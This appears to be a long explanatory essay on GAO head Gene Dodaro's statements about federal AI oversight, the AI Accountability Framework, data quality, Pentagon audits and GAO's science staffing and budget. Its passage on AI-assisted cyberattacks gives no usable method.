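# Gene Dodaro on Artificial Intelligence and Government Oversight

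## Dodaro's office and the record of what he said about AI

Gene Dodaro, a career federal official, headed the Government Accountability Office (GAO) from March 2008 until the end of December 2025. GAO is a legislative branch agency that audits federal programs for Congress. The president appoints its head, the Comptroller General, to a single 15-year term with the Senate's consent. From 2023 on, members of Congress asked Dodaro what artificial intelligence meant for the agencies he audited and for his own. His answers make most sense in light of his office, which gave him a broad view of the federal government but very little power to give it orders.

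### What GAO can and cannot do

GAO began in 1921 as a bookkeeping institution. Dodaro told a House subcommittee that by September 2023 fewer than one in ten of its staff were financial auditors (Committee on House Administration, *Legislative Branch Advancement*, 2024). Most of the work had become performance auditing, in which staff check whether a program does what Congress intended and at what cost. Economists, policy analysts, scientists and cybersecurity specialists now do much of this work.

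Congress decides most of what GAO looks at. GAO gives priority to work that a law or a committee report calls for, then to requests from committee chairs and from the senior member of the other party, which it treats alike. Requests from individual members come last, and in practice GAO had not taken them for some time because it lacked the staff. It had about 3,500 employees in 2023, compared with more than 5,000 when Dodaro joined. A member who wants GAO to study a question about AI therefore has to persuade a committee to request it.

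GAO's work ends in a report, usually with recommendations that agencies are not required to follow. Dodaro said that agencies adopt most of them voluntarily and carry out 77 percent within four years. Each year he wrote to the head of every department about the recommendations not yet carried out. When a change requires a law, GAO makes its suggestion to Congress. It had made 1,100 such suggestions since 2000, and Congress had acted on 80 percent of them.

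The remaining fifth includes some very large sums. In September 2023 Dodaro complained that Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, pays more for the same visit when the doctor is affiliated with a hospital. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that ending the difference would save $141 billion over ten years. Dodaro was still asking for the change in February 2025, when he gave a figure of $153 billion, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *The Government Accountability Office's 2025 High Risk List* (2025). He also told the committee that he "never thought it would be so hard to stop paying dead people." He had spent years trying to get Social Security's death records to the Treasury, a much simpler matter, and had won only a temporary arrangement.

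GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, a right Congress reaffirmed in 2017. It can also sue under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which limits a president's power to hold back money Congress has appropriated. Dodaro said in February 2025 that he was prepared to sue under the act but wanted to be sure of winning. The executive branch does not accept GAO's reading of that law. *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak, 2026) reported that the Trump administration has dismissed GAO's legal opinions on the ground that a legislative body has no authority over it.

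Neither route gives GAO a general power of enforcement. GAO can examine how a department chose, tested and now runs an AI system, publish its findings, and press for changes. It cannot license a model, fine a vendor or order a department to switch a system off. Even its examinations depend a good deal on cooperation. When GAO wanted to look into the access that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, had gained to Treasury payment systems, it first requested a meeting. Dodaro conceded that, as far as he knew, there had been no progress.

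### Advice without policy

Dodaro held that GAO should assess whether the government is doing something well and leave elected officials to decide whether it should be doing it at all. This rule came under some pressure at a September 2023 hearing, when the chair, Representative Stephanie Bice, an Oklahoma Republican, asked who had told GAO to draft legislative language, a practice he had mentioned. Dodaro said that some committees ask for drafts, which GAO supplies, sometimes without its name attached. On its own initiative, GAO drafts only in what he called "safe harbor areas", such as fraud: "Nobody is supporting fraud." He said it does not enter policy areas "unless we are asked to".

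He kept to this in February 2025, at a much angrier hearing. Democrats on the House oversight committee wanted him to condemn DOGE's mass firings, and Republicans wanted him to endorse them. He said that the government needed to become more efficient and that firing people and then trying to rehire them was not a best practice. When asked whether abolishing the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would be cutting waste, he called it a value judgment and a policy choice. "I am agnostic on the policy, that is for elected officials," he said of government programs in general.

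The line is harder to hold than he made it sound. Representative Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican, objected that GAO's report treated a disputed link between human activity and hurricanes as settled, and that it seemed to recommend more government as the remedy for failing government. Dodaro replied that GAO looks only at what disasters cost the government as an insurer and a property owner, and that it measures staffing against the tasks Congress has already set. That is a fair defense, but someone still has to choose which costs to highlight, and a politician who dislikes the result will see that choice as a policy decision.

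AI legislation also tests this distinction. Dodaro said in 2023 that GAO was helping Congress draft AI legislation, starting with the definition of AI, because the one in the defense authorization act of 2019 was "pretty broad". The definition determines which systems a law covers, so this technical help has political consequences. It fits his rule as long as the committees asked for it. Speaking as an auditor, he did not give an opinion in either hearing on whether Washington should license AI developers or slow them down.

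### The High-Risk List

The office's best-known tool is the High-Risk List, which GAO has kept since 1990 and updates at the start of each Congress. The list first covered programs prone to fraud, waste, abuse and mismanagement, and later added programs in need of transformation. To qualify, an area must put at least $1 billion at risk or threaten something such as public safety, national security, privacy or essential services. GAO rates each area's progress and can raise or lower the rating. In 2025 it downgraded the government's management of its buildings from "met" to "partially met".

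The list works by embarrassing agencies repeatedly. It comes with a congressional hearing, and the agencies on it know they will be back in two years. In his written testimony for February 2025, Dodaro said that when an area improved, Congress had usually acted, the agency's leaders had been committed, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, had been actively involved. Without these, an area can stay on the list for decades. Medicare and the Pentagon's weapons purchases have been on it since 1990.

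The 2025 list has 38 areas, and AI is not one of them. The only addition that year was federal disaster assistance. AI falls under cybersecurity, which has been on the list since 1997 and was the first area that GAO applied to the whole government. AI's modest place is clear from Dodaro's last major statement on the list, *Confronting High Risks and Fiscal Challenges Is Crucial* (Dodaro, 2025), written testimony for a Senate subcommittee on December 16, 2025. He called for greater federal efforts to understand private-sector technologies that affect cybersecurity, and gave AI as the example. In the same passage, he reported that GAO had made 4,441 cybersecurity recommendations since 2010 and that agencies had not fully carried out 593 of them.

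The missing entry has limited significance, because most areas on the list are programs or functions with a long record of losing money or failing the people they serve, and federal use of AI was too new to have such a record. But Dodaro had a say in what went on the list. He helped develop it before he ran the agency, and he spoke of designating areas in the first person. He could have proposed AI as a separate area in 2023 or 2025. When he left, the list gave Congress no regular occasion to ask how the government was managing AI as a subject in its own right.

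### Career and succession

Dodaro had worked at GAO since 1973 when he became acting Comptroller General in March 2008, after David Walker stepped down. President Obama nominated him for the permanent post, and the Senate confirmed him in December 2010 as the eighth Comptroller General. By February 2025 he had testified before Congress 220 times. His term ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown became acting Comptroller General.

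In 2023, Bice asked Dodaro what his successor would need. He wanted someone who understood management and policy broadly, beyond financial auditing, and who would preserve GAO's nonpartisan standing and treat its staff well. He did not list technical expertise, although he mentioned that the next head would have to lead scientists and cybersecurity experts.

As of early December 2026, GAO has no permanent head. President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, on November 16. Krawzak called it unprecedented to nominate a top OMB official to lead the agency that audits OMB. The Senate's homeland security committee approved the nomination on December 1 in an 8–7 party-line vote (Bracken, 2026, *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*). The full Senate has not yet voted, and the outcome is uncertain. Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring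 Republican, is keeping Ueland out of the group of nominees the Senate plans to confirm together (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*). Senator John Curtis, another Republican who had doubts, was persuaded after Ueland promised to protect GAO's independence, according to Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’*.

The quarrel is partly about procedure. By law, a commission of ten members of Congress from both parties and both chambers must send the president at least three names. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, said that it never met. Dodaro, who had been so careful in office, took a public position on this, joining Walker and the economist Steve Hanke in an article arguing that the law requires the commission's involvement and that every appointment since 1980 had followed it. Senator Rand Paul,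 the committee's chairman, said that waste and fraud had got worse during Dodaro's tenure because Congress acted on none of GAO's recommendations. That overstates the case, given the 80 percent that Dodaro had reported, but it describes the limits of the office well enough.

### When he spoke about AI

Dodaro's fullest early statement about AI is an answer he gave at a hearing on modernizing and strengthening GAO on September 27, 2023 (one press report misdated it to September 28). Four members of the House, all friendly, attended the session of the Subcommittee on Modernization. Dodaro used his five minutes to describe the agency's reach, its young recruits, its growing science and technology team and the national debt, and did not mention AI in them.

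Near the end of Dodaro's panel, Representative Derek Kilmer, a Washington Democrat, used his second round of questions to ask what a government shutdown would do to GAO, and then turned to AI. He said an earlier hearing had produced the idea that AI might write summaries of bills, which a person would then check. He asked how GAO saw AI's potential to help Congress and how the agency was using AI itself. Answering without notes from his opening statement, Dodaro described the GAO lab that was working on AI, the framework GAO had published in 2021 for auditing it, and a language model the agency had just brought in.

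Tim Persons, GAO's former chief scientist, spoke next and began with generative AI, which Dodaro had left out. He listed it among the fastest technological revolutions in history and warned that GAO and its sister agencies risked irrelevance if they took only half-measures. Persons had left for the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers earlier that year and stressed that the remarks were his own. They are not evidence of Dodaro's opinions, but they show that a witness at that hearing could make AI his main theme.

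The House hearing of February 25, 2025 on the High-Risk List is a stronger case. It ran for three hours and thirty members took a turn, but neither side mentioned AI. Dodaro's opening dealt with disaster relief, improper payments, unpaid taxes and failing computer systems. Others came closer to the subject when Cloud spoke of new technology tools in the hands of DOGE's young staff and Representative Jasmine Crockett spoke of federal investigations into Tesla cars in self-driving mode. When a member asked about the government's software purchases, Dodaro passed the question to Carol Harris, a GAO director for information technology. He often passed questions to his staff, and those answers should be attributed to them.

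Dodaro's other full answer on AI also came in reply to a question, from Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, in 2025. Both times he discussed AI in some detail, but only after someone asked. A handful of appearances out of more than 220 is a small sample, but the pattern is consistent with his having five minutes to open a hearing and considering the debt and improper payments more urgent.

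Dodaro gave his answer to Kilmer in live speech, so its emphasis and unfinished points are his own. The December 2025 testimony is better evidence of GAO's position than of his own. It was issued under his name and opens in the first person, but it presents its findings and recommendations as what "we" found and recommended, relies mainly on published GAO reports, and refers questions to two staff members. Since leaving office he has written one article for Fortune, published on November 17, 2026 with Hanke and Walker, about the appointment of the next Comptroller General.

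## How he said federal AI should be audited

In his September 2023 answer to Kilmer, Dodaro said AI has a lot of potential but, like other new technologies, carries legal, ethical and accuracy risks. GAO's Innovation Lab, the unit of its science and technology team that builds and tests data and AI tools, was working out how to audit AI in other agencies. It had already produced a framework covering governance, data, performance and monitoring. "We have criteria now so that we can audit AI," he said, according to the Committee on House Administration's transcript.

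In auditing, "criteria" are the requirements, drawn from a law, a contract or an accepted standard, against which an auditor compares what an agency does. If a benefits agency's software wrongly turns away 3 percent of applicants, an auditor can report the figure, but calling it a failure is harder until someone has decided what error rate is tolerable and who should have been monitoring it. By 2021 there were plenty of principles for AI. The Defense Department had adopted five, and an executive order of December 2020 set out nine for federal agencies. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which contains the framework, noted that there was little information on how to put such principles into a form that an outsider could audit.

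Dodaro took the same approach to legislation. He complained that the 2019 definition was broad and said, "Part of regulating it is first defining it." *Fraud and Improper Payments* (Sterling Thomas, 2026), a later GAO work, describes a borderline case. The Small Business Administration screened its early pandemic loans with a tool that applied fixed rules and looked for warning signs, and found $4.7 billion in loans that had gone to ineligible borrowers or unauthorized uses. Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, specified that the tool was not AI. A law on AI might therefore protect borrowers wrongly flagged by a learning system but not those wrongly flagged by a tool like this one, though both have the same problem. Dodaro did not say at the hearing how he would word the definition.

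### The AI Accountability Framework

The framework grew out of a forum that Dodaro convened on September 9 and 10, 2020, with 23 experts from government, industry and nonprofit groups. GAO staff then reviewed the literature, interviewed more specialists and asked program officials and outside experts to check the proposed practices. They published the framework on June 30, 2021. Three senior staff members signed the foreword: Tim Persons, chief data scientist Taka Ariga, and head of strategic planning Stephen Sanford. The text is therefore theirs, but Dodaro relied on it whenever he explained how GAO would audit AI.

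An auditor may be unable to see how an AI system reaches its results, either because the software is inherently hard to understand or because the vendor keeps its workings secret. To deal with this "black box" problem, forum participants wanted agencies to give outside assessors test results, logs of changes and a copy of the model or its code. That is a lot to ask of an agency that has bought a commercial product, because it may not have the code. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Ariga (2023) told the Senate's homeland security committee that commercial purchasing limited agencies' access to key information about their own systems.

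The framework has 31 practices under its four headings, each with questions to ask and audit procedures to follow. Nine concern governance. For these, an auditor asks what the system is for, who has authority to correct it, whether the agency has staff who understand it, and whether there is a plan for the risks specific to AI. The auditor also checks that the system complies with the law and that outsiders can find out how it works and where it falls short.

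The eight data practices cover both the data used to build a model and the data the system processes once it is running. A model built on reliable data can still go wrong if an agency later gives it poor data. Auditors check where the development data came from, how reliable it is, and whether developers chose and categorized the variables sensibly. They examine the operating data for bias, security and privacy.

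For the nine performance practices, an auditor looks first at the parts of a system and then at the whole. The auditor checks whether the agency has defined measures of success and tested against them, whether the results treat some groups unfairly, and whether there are procedures for a person to supervise the system. The five monitoring practices deal with what happens afterward. The agency has to decide how much "drift", or change over time in the data or the model, it will accept. It must also record any problems and corrections, and check periodically whether the system is still useful and whether it would be safe to expand.

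The framework is easiest to apply to a system that an agency has built for one task from its own records. It is harder to apply to a large commercial language model, because the agency can hardly document the origins of training text it has never seen. An auditor then has to rely more on performance and monitoring. The framework is not binding, but GAO can report that an agency ignored it.

### "The quality of the data is not good"

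Dodaro gave his other full answer on AI on April 29, 2025, at a Senate appropriations hearing on GAO's request for a 15 percent budget increase. Senator Heinrich asked about GAO's evaluation of the government's AI work. According to MeriTalk, Dodaro replied that GAO had issued more than 50 reports on the subject in recent years. He said GAO's audits across the government had shown him that "the quality of the data is not good". Agencies that put such data into AI systems had to worry about bias, accuracy and unintended consequences, he said, and GAO would make this a big focus of its work.

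Dodaro now put data first, though it had been one of four items in his 2023 answer. He described the framework as a way to audit algorithms "in terms of the data governance structure", which is too narrow because 23 of its practices cover other things. Still, the emphasis on data suited GAO, whose auditors have checked the reliability of government records for decades and can do so without seeing inside a model.

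He also wanted GAO to ask whether investments in AI were paying off and producing reliable results that helped programs meet their objectives. That will be difficult if agencies keep poor records. When GAO examined federal purchases of AI, officials at four agencies, including the Defense and Veterans Affairs departments, said their policies did not require them to collect lessons learned, such as which contract terms on testing and data rights had worked.

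DOGE's access to agency data made matters worse. GAO's stalled inquiry had progressed since February, and Dodaro told senators that GAO was now auditing the team's access at Treasury, Social Security, the government's personnel office and elsewhere, looking for DOGE's "digital footprint" and for any information put in or taken out. GAO checks the reliability of data before it begins any assessment, he said, and "this will add another element of complexity to it". GAO could no longer assume that nobody had altered the records since it last checked them, though Dodaro did not allege that DOGE had corrupted anything.

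### An illustration: the death file

To see how bad data leads to harm, suppose a program pays 1,000,000 living people and, by mistake, 5,000 dead ones. To stop the mistaken payments, it compares its rolls with a death file. The file lists all 5,000 dead people, but because of clerical errors it also lists 5,000 of the living, or 0.5 percent.

| | Flagged as dead | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dead recipients | 5,000 | 0 |
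| Living recipients | 5,000 | 995,000 |

The program flags 10,000 payments, and half of them are legitimate. The agency could still truthfully report that its tool caught every dead recipient and correctly classified 99.5 percent of the people on the rolls. A tool that flagged nobody would have the same accuracy. Machine learning alone would not fix the problem, because a model trained on this file would learn from 5,000 living people labeled as dead.

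An auditor would find the fault fastest with the framework's data questions. The auditor would ask who reports deaths to the file and how anyone corrects a wrong entry, then draw a sample of flagged people and try to reach them. In a sample of 200, about 100 would turn out to be alive. Only some of the performance questions would help the auditor find the fault. The framework calls for measures that are "precise, consistent, and reproducible", and the 99.5 percent figure meets all three criteria. To see the problem, the auditor would have to test the figure against the program's purpose of paying the right people and ask what share of the flags are correct.

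Supervision determines how much damage the error does. If a clerk checks each case before the money stops, 5,000 living people get an annoying letter; without that check, they miss a payment. An agency that monitored the system by logging its corrections would soon notice that it was reversing half its decisions. The framework's question about expansion also matters, because using the same file in a program with 1,000,000 living recipients and only 500 dead ones would flag 5,500 people, 91 percent of them wrongly.

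### GAO's evidence on data and fraud

Twenty days before Dodaro's Senate answer, Sterling Thomas (2025) gave Congress's Joint Economic Committee a longer version of his argument in *Fraud and Improper Payments*. GAO estimates that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year, which makes a machine that could detect it appealing. Thomas explained that the machine would learn from past payments that someone had labeled as accurate, improper without fraud, or fraudulent. Wrong labels would produce wrong results, including false alarms that delay or deny money to people entitled to it. With enough errors, staff would spend more time finding the AI's mistakes than they saved by using it.

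Good training labels are hard to find. A court or similar body must decide whether an act is fraud, and most suspicious payments never reach one. The label "improper" is also unreliable, because the law requires agencies to count a payment as improper in their estimates when they lack the documents to judge it. A model trained on such labels could learn to detect missing paperwork instead of fraud. Thomas said it was unclear whether government data would reliably provide the "ground truth" that these systems need, a more cautious judgment than the one Dodaro gave three weeks later.

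Thomas testified again on January 13, 2026, two weeks after Dodaro's term ended, this time to a House subcommittee. He repeated that agencies needed reliable data and a "human in the loop". At the Department of Housing and Urban Development, he said, incomplete and inconsistent records had made it harder to determine who was eligible for disaster grants and to oversee how fraud risks were handled. GAO had also compared the names of people receiving health insurance tax credits with Social Security's death data. In a preliminary analysis, it found more than 58,000 dead recipients, about 0.4 percent of the total for 2023. In 7,000 cases, the recorded date of death was before the person enrolled. The others may have signed up while alive, so the match identified cases to investigate but could not show how many were fraudulent.

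This evidence supports Dodaro's claim but doesn't quite establish it. GAO had found bad records in one program after another, and agencies had told it in a 2023 survey that they struggled even to get access to data for detecting fraud. But neither testimony includes a measure of data quality across the government. Dodaro's judgment of "not good" deserves weight because he had spent half a century reading audits, but an agency could reasonably ask which of its data he meant.

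Dodaro knew that imperfect data can still be very useful. Treasury put the net benefit of its first year with Social Security's full death records at $109 million. In his last radio interview as Comptroller General, written up in The Business of Government (2026), he said it was "just not true" that agencies have to give up safeguards to pay people quickly in an emergency. Checking against death records was one of the fast safeguards he had in mind. His support for these checks is compatible with his view that the data are imperfect, as long as someone checks the matches before a payment stops.

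### What happened at the Defense Department

In 2023 Dodaro told Kilmer that GAO was looking at AI across the government and had already done a lot of work at the Defense Department. The government-wide review counted about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI at 20 of 23 agencies and made 35 recommendations. The defense work began earlier and gives a better idea of what happens to such recommendations.

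GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) made seven recommendations, and the department agreed with all of them. GAO now counts six as implemented. One was to consider the framework's governance practices in future AI strategies, and the department's 2023 strategy included all four categories. Another was to plan how to bring users onto a shared platform for developing AI. The department later dropped the platform and adopted alternatives, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented. A department can therefore implement most of GAO's recommendations with little change in how well its systems work.

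The seventh recommendation, that the department define who is responsible for what when its branches collaborate on AI, is still open. In September 2024, officials expected to publish a charter for the chief AI office that October and a directive on responsibilities afterward. The charter came out in November, but the directive had not appeared by August 2025, when the department moved the office under a different official and ordered changes to the charter. Officials now expect to finish defining responsibilities in April 2027, five years after agreeing to do so. The department has also been slow to identify its AI staff. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) made three recommendations on this, and all three are still open.

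The latest audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* of October 14, 2026, concerns "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, including Maven, which identifies objects in images and video for military commanders. By then, the office in charge of Responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorized positions, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the audit. Of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan, 29 were unfinished in April 2026.

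GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Four reported that none of the requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would monitor its output continuously (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026). Ten cases cannot represent all 378, and GAO did not claim that they did. Still, whether an agency will monitor a system is one of the framework's most basic questions, and those three had not answered it.

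GAO recommended that the department define the council's responsibilities, set a schedule for its meetings, and address the staff shortage. The department agreed, as it had in 2022. None of this concerns how accurate Maven or any other system is. These are governance findings that GAO could make about almost any neglected office, and they are probably the ones it can make most confidently from outside. They matter because the department needs staff to test the systems. But Congress still needs more evidence to know whether the investments pay off, which was Dodaro's question in 2025.

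Another difficulty is that auditors often judge a department by its own guidance, which the department can change. In January 2026, for example, the Secretary of Defense issued a new AI strategy that put speed first and defined Responsible AI as using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. GAO argues that responsible use would help troops adopt AI quickly and with confidence, and the department made much the same case in its own 2022 plan.

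GAO has asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI. Dodaro had described this approach in Nextgov's *Exit interview* in December 2025, saying, "Congress is our enforcement authority."

### Regulation, cybersecurity and the companies

In the same interview he listed GAO's larger role in science and technology among his main achievements. He said GAO had given Congress great support on AI "to be able to regulate that technology". This is as close as he came to discussing regulation in his last weeks in office. In keeping with his practice of staying out of policy, he did not say that Congress should regulate AI, or how.

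His remarks on cybersecurity from this period are less detailed. The Business of Government's account says AI holds "both promise and peril" for computer security, but those are the interviewer's words. In its passage on AI and quantum computing, the article quotes Dodaro as saying that such developments are "radically changing things", including in the military and the workforce.

GAO has since given more detail. Its *AI and Cybersecurity*, published November 20, 2026, describes attackers using AI agents that carry out several stages of an attack with little human help. In one case from June 2026, attackers used several agents to test malicious code against different security products and find ways past them. In another, from February, someone with little skill used commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. Simple precautions would have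 made the second attack much harder, and Dodaro had spent years urging agencies to act faster on computer security. Defenders also use AI, but GAO found that their tools are hard to test and that defenders lack data and guidance on using them. It offered policy options, such as more places to test AI safely.

As far as the record shows, Dodaro did not publicly discuss the risks that the companies developing the most advanced AI might pose. He did not say whether they could keep control of their systems, whether anyone should test a model before its release, or what the government should do if a company's safeguards failed. His job explains much of this silence, since GAO audits federal programs and Congress chooses most of its subjects. But it does not explain all of it, because GAO also studies private technology for Congress, and its staff wrote the framework for organizations that build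 AI as well as for those that buy it. Neither Kilmer nor Heinrich asked him about the companies, so his silence is weak evidence of what he thought of them.

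## His case for more scientists and technologists at GAO

GAO's framework tells auditors to ask for an AI system's test results and, where possible, its code, which helps only if someone at GAO can understand them. In *Guest Spotlight*, a farewell article for GAO's blog, Dodaro (2026) wrote more broadly that GAO "must have the know-how to audit these emerging advancements". He said the agency barely had computers when he joined.

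The other half of his case concerned Congress. In several interviews at the end of his term, he said that science and technology was evolving "faster than any time in human history". Members still have to make decisions about it, and he wanted those decisions to be informed and on time. He said that members hear from plenty of people, but that GAO has no agenda. The claim about human history is rhetorical and hard to test, but his argument depends only on the weaker claim that technology moves faster than Congress, which few members would dispute.

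Dodaro wanted the same group of people to both audit and advise, which are different jobs. They would have to find out whether a particular agency's system works, and also explain technologies that agencies may not have bought yet and set out what Congress could do about them.

### From one chief scientist to a team

In 1972, Congress founded a separate agency for the advisory work, the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress shut it down in 1995, and attempts to revive it have failed, as FedScoop's *GAO creates new team to ‘enhance and expand’ science and technology work* recounted. GAO began doing technology assessments in 2002, when Walker ran the agency and Dodaro was his second in command. In 2008, while acting head, Dodaro hired GAO's first chief scientist, Tim Persons.

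Congress pushed for the big expansion. In its spending bill for fiscal 2019, it asked GAO to create "a new more prominent office" for technology and science, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank. GAO launched the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in January 2019 and put Persons and John Neumann, a GAO manager, in charge. Nextgov's *GAO Will Pour $15 Million Into New Tech Assessment Office in 2020* (2019) reported that GAO planned to expand the team from 49 staff to 70 by the end of the year. Not all of them were new to the agency, as GAO (2019) described the first step as both transferring and hiring people.

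Dodaro claimed some of the credit. He told the House subcommittee in September 2023 that he had been trying to grow this work for decades before Congress became "a full partner", and that it needed to keep growing. In GAO's podcast *Gene L. Dodaro, the 8th Comptroller General of the United States* (2026), recorded in his last weeks in office, he again said that he had "definitely flagged" science and technology as an area for growth, and that Congress ultimately agreed and paid for it. The 2008 hire supports his account, but the group stayed small for another decade, until appropriators asked for something larger.

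In October 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises governments on management, examined six kinds of scientific help for Congress and found gaps in four: short and medium-length reports, consultation, contact with outside experts, and "horizon scanning", the search for technologies that will matter years from now. It recommended strengthening the existing agencies and creating a small advisory office for science in Congress. GAO, assessing its own work, now considers the gaps substantially closed. Congress still had no such office when Persons urged it to create one in September 2023.

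### What the team produces

Dodaro (2025) listed science and technology as one of five priorities in *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request*, his written statement to House appropriators on April 9, 2025. He reported 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers since 2019, and more than 90 consultations in 2024.

Technology assessments are the longest of these products. Staff review a technology with the help of outside experts and usually end with policy options, which leave the choice to Congress. For example, the assessment of AI in forecasting natural hazards found that machine learning was speeding up and improving forecasts of storms, floods and wildfires, but that limited data could make them less accurate in rural areas. One of its five policy options was to close those data gaps. Unlike most of its work, GAO often starts these assessments on its own initiative so that they can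 serve several committees at once.

The explainers, called Science & Tech Spotlights, take about three months to produce. One from March 2024 covers deepfakes, which are images, video or audio faked or altered with AI. In it, GAO warned that detection tools had limited success outside the laboratory and that exposing a fake might not stop it from spreading.

In a July 2024 consultation, GAO's experts commented on a draft AI bill for a committee chair within 24 hours. On another occasion, they advised committee staff on several AI bills for six months. Of GAO's products, consultations best address Dodaro's worry about timing. They are also the hardest for an outsider to judge, because the advice is informal and the number of consultations doesn't show how good it was.

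The team also does ordinary audits, some of which require laboratory testing. For a 2023 report, GAO bought 12 prenatal supplements and had them tested. Eleven had at least one nutrient above or below the amount on the label. Policy analysts could have reviewed the labeling rules on their own, but they would have needed technical help to find these discrepancies.

By early 2025 the team had issued 67 audit reports with 210 recommendations, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). Agencies had agreed with 194 of the recommendations and carried out 94, or 45 percent of the total. Dodaro cited a rate of 77 percent for GAO as a whole, but that rate is measured after four years, and a third of the team's reports had come out in fiscal 2024.

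Dodaro never based his case for hiring scientists on AI alone, and the case would hold without it. AI accounts for eight of the 32 assessments and five of the 53 explainers, and his budget statement mentions it alongside quantum computing, regenerative medicine and the recovery of critical minerals. Demand for quick advice on AI was strong, however, and GAO counted more than 67 consultations on it in 2023 and 2024.

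### Did the staff triple?

Dodaro often said that GAO had "tripled" its people in this field, but he gave different accounts of what had tripled. GAO's yearly figures for the science and technology team resolve most of the ambiguity.

| Fiscal year | Staff | Compared with 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 49 | 1.0 |
| 2020 | 98 | 2.0 |
| 2021 | 116 | 2.4 |
| 2022 | 136 | 2.8 |
| 2023 | 157 | 3.2 |
| 2024 | 166 | 3.4 |
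| 2025 (projected) | 175 | 3.6 |

In September 2023 he used the word for "that group", the science and technology team. He was right, since the team had 157 people when the fiscal year ended three days after the hearing. He also said that more than 100 team members had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and that 36 had PhDs. The PhD figure fits the trend in GAO's counts, which rose from 32 in July 2022 to 42 in early 2025.

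The starting point makes the team's growth look a little larger, because the team was filling up quickly in 2019. Measured from the 70 people GAO planned to have by that December, the team had grown 2.4 times by 2024. Growth also slowed, from a doubling in the first year to only nine more people in 2024. GAO (2022) had expected 149 staff by September 2022 and 165 in 2023, and it missed both targets.

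In his letter of June 25, 2025, Dodaro claimed more broadly that GAO had tripled its "science and technology capacity since 2019". The science team's headcount is not enough to show that capacity tripled across the whole agency, because other parts of GAO also employ technical people. The information technology and cybersecurity team, for example, has hired 121 specialists since 2019, though that figure does not subtract the people who left.

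The weakest version of the claim is that GAO had tripled the number of staff working on AI. MeriTalk attributed this to Dodaro after the Senate hearing of April 29, 2025, but it was paraphrasing him, and his written *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025) for that hearing does not contain the claim. The Innovation Lab had only 15 people that year. Most likely, either Dodaro or the reporter applied the figure for the whole team to its AI work alone.

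The "approximately 160 scientists" in the January 2026 account by The Business of Government is probably a similar mistake. That figure is close to the size of the entire team, which also includes policy analysts, communicators and administrators, so the number of scientists is smaller. The team's staff tripled between 2019 and 2023, as stated in the September 2023 version, but nothing supports a tripling of AI staff.

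### The 2025 budget dispute

The growth depended on funding, which was short by 2025. Congress had given GAO $811.9 million in both 2024 and 2025, and GAO expected its staff to shrink from 3,571 to 3,445 in 2025. For fiscal 2026 Dodaro asked for $933.9 million, which would have restored most of the lost jobs. He had reason to expect less, because Congress had given GAO less than it requested every year since 2019, and the shortfall had grown from $24 million to $104 million, according to figures in the National Taxpayers Union's *Cutting Congress’s Watchdog Would Be a Costly Mistake*.

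On June 23, 2025, the Republican majority on the House subcommittee responsible for GAO's budget approved about $415 million for the agency, a cut of nearly half, over loud Democratic opposition. Democrats said the cut reflected White House anger at GAO's investigations into whether the administration could withhold money that Congress had approved. This is the opponents' account of the motive, but it gains some weight from a second House Republican proposal that year to limit GAO's power to sue over withheld funds, since saving money alone would not explain that proposal.

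Dodaro wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee two days after the vote. According to MeriTalk, he warned of "grave, pervasive" effects and said that GAO would immediately have to shed at least 2,200 people, or 63 percent of its workforce. The percentage cut in jobs is larger than the percentage cut in funding partly because buildings and computer systems cost much the same however many people use them. Under GAO's 2025 spending plan, these fixed costs would have left enough to pay a little under half the staff. Severance and unused leave could account for at least some of the remaining difference.

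In a separate passage on science and technology, he wrote that the cut would reverse what Congress had told GAO to build, and that GAO's capacity "would regress, and we would lose highly specialized talent". If the losses had fallen evenly, the team of 166 would have dropped to about 61, close to its size in its first year. Rebuilding it would then have taken years, as building it had.

It was sensible for Dodaro to argue for these staff separately, because GAO's usual defense does not cover their work very well. He liked to cite the return on GAO's budget, which he put at $123 for every dollar over six years. The National Taxpayers Union, a group that campaigns for lower taxes and spending, opposed the cut on similar grounds and estimated a return of about $76 for 2024. But most of that money comes from things like Medicaid rules and canceled construction. An explainer on deepfakes may be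 worth having even if it produces no measurable savings, so Dodaro had to defend that sort of work by pointing out that Congress had asked for it.

Congress rejected the cut and kept GAO's budget at $811.9 million for fiscal 2026. This averted the collapse Dodaro had warned of in June, but it did not include the money to rebuild that he had requested in April. He told Nextgov in December that the funding was "a far cry from what was proposed" and reflected strong support in both parties. He also admitted that GAO would have to absorb rising costs within that budget.

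### Should the team have its own law?

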